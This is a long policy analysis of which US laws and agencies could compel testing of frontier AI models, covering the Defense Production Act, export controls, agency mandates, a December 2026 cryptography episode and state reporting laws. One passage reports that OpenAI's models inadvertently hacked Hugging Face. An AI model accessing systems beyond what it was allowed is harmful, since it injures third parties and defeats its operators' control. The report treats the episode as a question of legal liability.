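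In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to 2031. The bill would also limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a president would have to declare one before using those powers to get a model tested.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The effect on section 705 is less clear. The Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions exempt from expiry, yet the section's own text extends its power for two years after the act ceases to be in effect. A developer that received a subpoena during a lapse would therefore have an extra reason to challenge it. One exempt provision lets companies make voluntary agreements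 for national defense with protection from antitrust suits. This could help developers that want to share safety findings or agree on common tests.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Once he declares a national emergency, he can investigate, regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and require reports about those dealings. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions.

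The argument for using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act on frontier models is that foreign governments and criminals may steal the models or use them for attacks, and that developers have foreign customers and investors. The 2023 executive order on AI used the act in a limited way, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

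A testing order aimed at an American developer would be much harder to defend. If officials fear what the model itself can do, the source of the threat is domestic. And if a few foreign shareholders were enough to bring the model within the act, the president could regulate almost any large American business. The act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Courts have not settled whether the exemption covers model weights.

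The Supreme Court has since narrowed the act, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that the president's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. After that ruling, the government would struggle to argue that the same word lets a president require laboratory tests.

The Communications Act is even less promising. Under section 606(c), after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or let the government use them. Bullock and colleagues include the section in their survey because computers emit such radiation, though they rate its use as unlikely. However, the power to close devices covers only those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress wanted to stop enemy bombers from homing in on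 American transmitters. Even without this limit, the section would only let the president shut down or take over equipment, and it contains nothing about evaluating the software that runs on it.

### Export controls

Ball and Frazier's shortlist of possible powers, published in May 2026, left out export controls, which the government used against Anthropic five weeks later.

The Commerce Department can require a license to export goods, software or technology that matters to national security. Bullock and colleagues explain that an export can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. An American company may therefore need a license to let its foreign engineers work on its products.

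The export rules do not give officials a general right to test a company's models, but they could arguably support testing indirectly. If a developer needs a license, the department can ask for information before granting it and can attach conditions, so it could insist on an evaluation. In practice, this could work as a testing requirement for any developer that serves users worldwide through a single online service.

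A developer could object that such a condition uses export powers to control what Americans may use at home. It could also avoid the condition by serving only verified Americans and keeping foreign employees away from the model, although Anthropic could not separate its users this way in June. The rules also generally exempt software that its owner has published without restrictions. This creates a perverse incentive, because a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights may escape a control that binds a more cautious competitor.

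The June order came three days after the public launch of Fable 5. It followed another company's claim to have jailbroken a model, or bypassed its safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, so a judge may never consider its legality.

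### How judges would read these laws

The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), makes it riskier to base a testing order on an old statute. Under the doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Judges are especially skeptical when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old law, or when Congress has considered the same policy without enacting it.

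Compulsory testing before release would invite this challenge. The DPA dates from 1950, frontier AI is among the most valuable industries in the country, and Congress is debating bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would bar officials from using certain other laws against developers. A one-time demand for existing test results is less vulnerable to it, because it would cost a few companies relatively little and would resemble surveys the Commerce Department has carried out for decades.

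The government would answer that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied it in that field. But in the tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, although the president had declared an emergency. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so a developer might win without the doctrine.

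The second development is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended 40 years of *Chevron* deference. Until then, if a statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation even when they would have chosen another. The Commerce Department could have argued that "inspection" of property reasonably includes running a model, and a court might have had to accept that. Now a judge decides what the word means and gives the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

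Congress can still leave a judgment to the executive branch, and the phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" in section 705 seems to do this. A judge would probably accept the president's view that the government needs a developer's cyber test results, but would decide independently whether section 705 lets officials test the model. Export controls are harder to challenge in court, because Congress exempted them from the ordinary statute on judicial review, on which *Loper Bright* was based. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but both claims are hard to win.

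### A broad and a narrow reading

Bullock and colleagues are much more optimistic about existing law than Ball and Frazier.

| Power | Bullock and colleagues: likelihood of use for AI oversight | Ball and Frazier: fit with mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title VII, including section 705 | Already in use, reasonably likely to be used further | Runs counter to the title's marginal role |
| DPA Title I | Reasonably likely | No clear basis |
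| DPA Title III | Reasonably likely | No clear basis |
| Export controls | Already in use, likely to be used further | Not discussed |
| IEEPA | Already in use, may be used further | A stretched reading that courts would likely reject |
| Communications Act | Unlikely | A stretched reading that courts would likely reject |

The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Bullock and colleagues looked for any power that might help the government track or license AI hardware or the creation and spread of models. They deliberately included doubtful powers, and estimated how likely officials were to use each one, not how likely courts were to uphold its use. Their short answer on whether existing law could support a complete oversight regime was "no". Ball and Frazier asked only whether the president could force developers into a review before release.

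They disagree about section 705. The broader reading seems better on whether the government can compel reports, and the narrower one on whether it can compel access to models. Bullock and colleagues were also the better guide to what the government would do. For its export order in June, the administration needed only a legal basis plausible enough that Anthropic would comply at once.

### Pressure where the law is unclear

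In spring 2026, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give more organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organizations already had access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, and Anthropic planned to add about 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relays this from a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous official, who cited security and computing power. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from May, officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

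These concerns may have been sensible, but neither report identifies a statute that would have let the White House block the expansion. In early June, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Officials may have dropped their objection, or it may have delayed the expansion, but it did not keep the model within the original group for long. The export order, which did have the force of law, came later that month and took effect within hours.

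The government can also use its purchasing power, as the Pentagon did with the supply-chain designation that Anthropic was challenging in court. But in April the White House was negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos despite the blacklisting effort, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks later agencies across the government were "clamoring" for the model, and that even the Pentagon could still use Anthropic's models while the case continued. A threat to stop buying is weak when the government badly wants the product, and it is weakest for the most capable models, which the government has the most reason to test.

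Unclear law can still favor the government in the short term. A developer about to launch a product may obey an order of doubtful legality because a lawsuit would take longer than complying and could antagonize officials whose help it will need later. The government can also withdraw the order before a court rules, which leaves it able to threaten a similar order in the future.

This approach can also discourage cooperation. After the June order, an unnamed lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers might wonder why they should work with the government if they thought its tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that companies would compete for political favors rather than for customers. Neither prediction has clearly come true, since some developers have kept sharing models. But a statute with published criteria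 would give developers less reason to worry that volunteering a model could lead to a ban.

### An order to the reluctant developer

Suppose the president wants to force the hypothetical developer, three weeks from launch, to let officials test its model. He could start with section 705, if Congress has kept the DPA in force. The Commerce Department could subpoena the company's own test results, its security measures and a description of how its engineers use the model. The department should set a short deadline, because the 30 days allowed under the 2024 proposal would end after the launch. The subpoena would have a good chance in court, but it would be of little use if the company had never tested the model against well-defended networks.

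A demand for the model itself would probably lead to a lawsuit. The developer could ask a judge to suspend the order, arguing that a power to inspect property does not include running experiments on an unreleased product, and the judge might well agree. The president would also have to reconcile the order with the clause against mandatory preclearance in his own Executive Order 14409. He could amend that clause in a day, but the change of position would help the developer's case.

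Export controls would put the most pressure on the company. A letter requiring a license for any foreign access could make a worldwide launch impossible, and officials could offer to withdraw the letter if the company agreed to a test. If the company refused, it could still release the model to customers it had verified as American, and its American engineers could keep using it. Officials would then have limited the launch without learning what the model can do.

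## What existing agencies are not empowered to do

Federal agencies also have powers they can use without waiting for the president. Five have an obvious stake in frontier AI, but none has a mandate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

In the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Mitt Romney and four colleagues cited testimony from a September 2023 subcommittee hearing that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme security risks from frontier models. Their bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and required eight federal bodies to lend it staff, but it died within weeks. The agencies' own statutes are better evidence of what they lack the authority to do, because the bill's finding only repeats that testimony.

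| Agency | Mandate | Strongest relevant power | Trigger | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Standards, measurement, voluntary model testing | Testing agreements | A developer's consent | A developer that declines |
| CISA | Defending civilian federal networks, helping critical infrastructure | Directives to civilian agencies; a response fund | A threat to federal systems; a declared significant incident | Developers' models and release decisions |
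| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, energy, national laboratories | Control of nuclear weapons data | Actual or threatened disclosure | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities |
| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence, security of classified and military systems | Directives to those systems' operators | A threat to those systems | Private research and commercial products |
| FTC | Consumer protection and competition | Orders to file reports; action against unfair or deceptive practices | The commission's own decision; a misleading claim or likely consumer injury | Testing or approval before release |

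### Standards, nuclear secrets and signals intelligence

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies can generally ignore unless a contract or another law makes them binding. A 2002 law, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST investigators enter the site of a deadly building failure and subpoena evidence. They have no similar power to investigate an AI model, even after a disaster.

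The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI, suggests that the center might need incident reports, subpoenas, access to models and oversight of computing power. It also says that current authorities may suffice for the center's core missions. That is plausible as long as developers consent, because the center needs no legal power over developers to test models they volunteer or to advise the president. The proposal would let CAISI's director call emergency meetings of senior national security officials, which might get a warning to the president within hours but would not oblige a developer to do anything.

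The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories through the National Nuclear Security Administration. Scientists there have the classified knowledge needed to tell whether a model's answers about weapon design are correct. The department also helps administer the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an unusually forceful law that restricts data on nuclear weapon design even when a private person produced it. Under the act, the government can ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

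In principle, a judge could use the same law to block the release of a model that explains bomb design. Bullock and colleagues rate the act's use for AI oversight as "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation. A developer could probably satisfy a court by blocking a narrow set of answers. The act also could not be used against a model for designing viruses or breaking into banks. Some senators have proposed a broader testing program at the department.

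The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. It can direct the operators of those networks to fix a weakness, and they can pass the requirement on to suppliers through contracts. The NSA has no comparable power over a company that sells to the public, and it generally needs a court order to target an American company's communications.

Even so, the agency may have more influence than its legal powers suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It compared this to a secret regulatory regime. It did not identify the models or a law that would let officials reject one, and Executive Order 14409 cannot provide that authority. If the account is right, the developers probably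 agreed, perhaps with June's export order in mind.

### The FTC's power to ask questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power to demand information. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order almost any company to report on its business and practices, even if it does not suspect a violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors, asking about their partnerships. The FTC could plausibly ask every frontier developer to report the dangerous abilities it has found in its models, including models that only its staff use. Bullock and colleagues think the FTC may use its powers to track models but is unlikely to use those powers for licensing.

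To act on the answers, the commission must show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the commission could argue, before anyone is hurt, that releasing a model with weak safeguards is unfair because criminals will use it to steal from people's bank accounts. It would have more trouble making that argument about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because a court might doubt that Congress left such matters to a consumer agency.

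The FTC can impose severe remedies. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with customers' pictures. But the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a contested case can take years.

### Declaring a significant incident

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems. It can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable device connected to critical infrastructure. Neither power helps it learn anything about a new model. Ball and Frazier want CISA to use a 2021 addition to the Homeland Security Act, which lets the government declare a significant incident and spend money on the response.

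The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the declaration after consulting the national cyber director, and cannot delegate the decision. The secretary must determine that a specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that resources other than the fund are likely to be insufficient to deal with it.

Almost any serious attack would do enough harm to be significant, but the statute defines "incident" more narrowly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority". Releasing an AI model is lawful, so the secretary would have to rely on the attacks expected to follow.

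A declaration lets CISA coordinate the response and draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund can provide public bodies and private companies with technical help, such as malware analysis, and grants for new hardware or software and for technical contractors. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

Suppose CAISI finds, ten days before launch, that the hypothetical developer's model can break into hospital networks, and the secretary makes a declaration in response. CISA could then send specialists to hospitals that want them and pay to replace some of their oldest equipment. The declaration would not require the developer to answer questions, improve its safeguards or delay the launch.

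Another drawback of a declaration is that the secretary must publish it in the Federal Register within 72 hours. It cannot name an affected private company, but if it appeared shortly before a well-known launch, people could easily guess what it was about. Attackers would learn that officials consider hospitals exposed, perhaps before the hospitals had fixed anything.

The secretary can avoid some of this by arranging standby contracts with private incident responders, which the statute allows before any declaration and the fund can pay for. These contracts may be the most useful part of the law for a model launch because they do not require predicting a particular attack.

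### Where the mandates leave gaps

Many of these powers apply only after someone has suffered harm or a company has sold something. This works tolerably well for products whose failures are small and frequent, because regulators can learn from early cases, but it works badly for a model whose first serious misuse could be a disaster. It works even worse if the developer has published the model's weights.

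Agencies have more difficulty regulating a model that a company uses only internally. The model has no customers to mislead and is not on the market, and export controls have little to apply to if the company keeps foreign staff away from it. The FTC could ask about such a model but would struggle to show consumer injury. Even the 2024 Senate bill might not have covered it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were "accessible to users in the United States", and defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could have argued that its own engineers were not users in that sense.

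Some agencies regulate particular industries, but no regulator is responsible for the whole of a general-purpose model, which may write code for a bank and answer questions from a chemist. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews medical software, but its authority depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A developer that markets a model for general use and tells customers not to rely on it for diagnosis can usually avoid the agency's review.

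Agencies cannot always share what they know. If the FTC compels a developer to hand over trade secrets, such as test results, the FTC Act generally lets it share them with law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes. CAISI is not a law enforcement agency, so it would probably need the developer's consent to see the results. Energy Department scientists can discuss restricted nuclear data only with people who hold the right clearance. Hospital staff would likewise need clearance to receive a classified warning from the NSA, though the NSA can sometimes write an unclassified version.

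A 2002 law limits how other agencies can use information that companies give CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. If a company voluntarily and in good faith submits sensitive information about critical infrastructure to the department, other agencies generally cannot use it directly in a civil case against that company. Congress wanted to encourage companies to report weaknesses, and the protection probably does. If it covered a developer's warning about its own model, the FTC would need independent evidence to sue.

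Executive Order 14409 addresses part of this problem with its clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to identify vulnerabilities and coordinate patches in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. But an executive order cannot override the statutes that restrict sharing, and a list of software flaws would not show officials what an unreleased model can do.

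### Whether ordinary law is enough

Some people think the government needs no special powers over AI, because existing law already punishes fraud, hacking and dangerous products. The administration has partly taken this approach. Its June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize enforcing existing criminal statutes against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Austin and Barsky, 2026, *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*).

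Relying on existing liability and consumer protection laws has several advantages. These laws apply to any technology, so Congress does not have to define a frontier model and keep the definition up to date. A company that expects to pay damages for an accident also has a reason to prevent it. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents that no regulator has seen. And if a developer publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as deceptive, provided it matters to customers.

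Criminal statutes that require knowledge or intent are hard to apply to AI accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. If no one at OpenAI intended the break-in, prosecutors would have a weak case. They would have a stronger one against a company that noticed an intrusion and let it continue. The statutes on biological and chemical weapons, as Bullock and colleagues summarize them, similarly forbid *knowingly* developing such weapons or, for chemical ones, assisting in their development. An AI developer whose model helps a stranger build such a weapon usually lacks that knowledge.

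Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, and OpenAI's report would help its case. The victim of a criminal who misused a model would have a harder time, because the victim would have to show which model the criminal used, and the developer could reply that the criminal was the real cause of the loss. Product liability law may help, since a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2025, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. A small developer also could not pay for a very large disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less.

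For everyday harms, I would expect ordinary law to do most of the work, and a testing agency would add little.

It gives officials no way to find out about a danger that has not yet injured anyone, such as the cryptography findings of December 2026.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

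No one had broken a law, sold a defective product or deceived a customer, and no federal statute clearly required the companies to report a mathematical discovery. Officials learned of it because the companies chose to tell them. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress, in private conversations that began in the summer.

Accounts of the government's response mostly describe it as a request. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added that Google had paused too, and cited anonymous sources who dated Anthropic's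 pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei also wrote that the administration "asked", but was unsure whether every company had complied.

*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) calls the pause an "order" in one sentence and a request in another. The article relies on Reuters, which described a request, so "order" is probably loose wording. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

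Official statements also suggest there was no order. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office described "partnership and collaboration" with AI companies and mentioned no restriction on research. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that three days later the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called on developers to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed that voluntary accord, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Clayton would have had less need to remind companies of their commitment if he had had a legal power to invoke.

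Anthropic's publications suggest that the company was not under a general ban. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. On November 30, during the reported pause, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown that work to the government and outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The research may have predated the pause, but no one stopped Anthropic from publishing it.

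The clearest requirements in the episode applied to the government itself. A June executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The NSA's December guidance was aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors, so a bank could ignore it.

The NSA may want firmer controls. Reuters reported that the agency had shown companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could discover with AI. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

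### What law could have backed an order

The NSA's power over government networks does not extend to a private laboratory's research. The agency also could not have classified the findings, because the executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Officials could classify their own analysis and show it only to company employees who held clearances and signed secrecy agreements. Those employees would have a legal duty to protect what officials told them, but the company would still control its independent work.

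The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer, because it lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency considers disclosure harmful. In 1978 the NSA used it against two inventors of encryption devices but withdrew both orders after protests. However, the act applies to patent applications, and a company that has found a flaw in an algorithm does not need to file one.

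Export controls could have kept foreign employees away from some of the work, disrupting the companies' research teams, but American employees could have continued. The Defense Production Act might have supported a demand for a report on the findings, but not a pause. To order a pause, the president would have had to rely on the office's own national security powers, a risky legal basis after *Youngstown*.

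An order against publication would also have raised a First Amendment problem, because courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged rules that required a license to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. An order to stop experiments might be easier to defend than one to stop publishing, but a statute would still have to authorize it.

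CISA's fund would not have helped much either. It can pay to replace vulnerable hardware and software, which many organizations will need to do. But the agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which makes it hard to declare that an incident is likely to occur imminently. Adversaries may already be collecting encrypted messages to read later, so the harm could begin years before anyone can identify an incident.

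Sam Altman, whose company had reportedly paused its code-breaking research, told a podcast that the government was right to claim the final say over how companies conduct such work, according to The Jerusalem Post. Existing law gives the government less authority than that. Congress could pass a narrow statute on code-breaking research, but it would have to choose who enforces it, and the NSA is an awkward candidate because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert whom Wheatley quotes, doubts that any such rule would work because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". His objection is strongest against a long ban. A pause of a few months could still give defenders time to replace weak systems if every laboratory close to the same discovery agreed to it, including those that had never told the government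 what they found.

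## Authority to require information and incident reports

An agency must know that a model exists before it can ask to test it. Evaluators also need to know what the developer's own tests found, how the developer's staff already use the model, and what has gone wrong with it. In late 2026, no federal law required frontier developers to report this information routinely. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to report most of it, and a bill in Congress would replace the state rules with federal ones.

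Each kind of information depends on a different legal duty. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report, from which officials can learn that the model exists and how it performed in tests. A registration requirement lets officials know which companies to watch. The developer's frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, shows which test results it would treat as alarming. Regular summaries of the risks from internal use can cover a model that has no customers yet, and incident reports cover failures.

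These duties give officials much less warning than the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have. Under the state laws and the federal bill, a developer can publish its release report on the day the model comes out.

### The state laws

While the federal debate was stalled, the California Legislature passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law starts with what Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls "structured transparency", which could build evidence for later regulation.

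SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish and follow a framework that explains, for example, how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages the risks of internal use. A company can choose lenient thresholds for dangerous abilities because the state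 does not set them.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a bank's network may fall outside the definition, because a human is overseeing the attack.

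Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize, although it might be violating its own framework. Cal OES has opened a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports from developers and the public, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

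A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The original version of New York's law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and follows California's law closely. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management.

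New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone its report by keeping an internal investigation open. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the period began.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts. They file it with an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and pay for that office's work. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not decide whether a model is safe.

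Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill's engrossed text also contains New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar disclosure statement (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315).

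| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
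| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. A startup with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue has the same duty to report an incident as OpenAI, but California cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to report one.

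The laws also differ in scope. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research. SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit and may apply to developers outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Federal evaluators see state reports only if a state passes them on. California's officials may send incident reports to the federal government but do not have to. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries of internal use. New York's office may share both the incident reports and the summaries. The public will learn even less, because California's first report on incidents, due on January 1, 2027, will contain anonymized and aggregated information, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

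Employees can supply some of the information a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. This gives officials a source the company does not control, though engineers outside the safety teams may not be protected.

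### The federal bill and its tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it had apparently not reached a committee vote.

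The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. Any company above it is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

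The spending test makes it harder for a company to avoid the heavier duties by earning little while it trains expensive models. But a developer must meet both tests to move up a tier. A company that raised $20 billion from investors and spent it on a model for its own researchers would stay in the lowest tier as long as it had almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents but not the risks of internal use, which are what officials would most want to know about such a company.

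The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This limit protects small companies if the agency tries to expand its jurisdiction. However, the limit fits badly with the standard the Under Secretary must apply, which is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk while accounting for more efficient algorithms and hardware. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that standard would favor a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one.

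California's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions every year, whether broader or narrower, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This is slower than updating the definitions by regulation, but it at least gives lawmakers a regular warning when the threshold has become too high.

### What section 4 would require

Most of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties are in Section 4. Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it, as under the state laws. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following only rules of its own choosing.

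All frontier developers would have to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report would list each catastrophic risk assessment the company carried out under its framework, along with the results. Companies in the lowest tier would not need a framework, so their reports may contain no risk assessments.

A developer could delay publishing this report if it released the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that release. This arrangement would have suited Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, because officials would have received the test results while the public and potential attackers would not have. The duty does not cover a model that outsiders receive mainly to develop or evaluate it.

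Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The state laws only require them to keep the removed information for five years. Requiring the complete copy may be the bill's most useful change for evaluators, because the details that would help an attacker are often the ones needed to judge a test.

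A large developer would submit a confidential summary of an assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. The state laws require summaries of "any assessment", but the federal wording seems to assume that the company makes one, so it would be harder for a company to reply that it had never assessed these risks.

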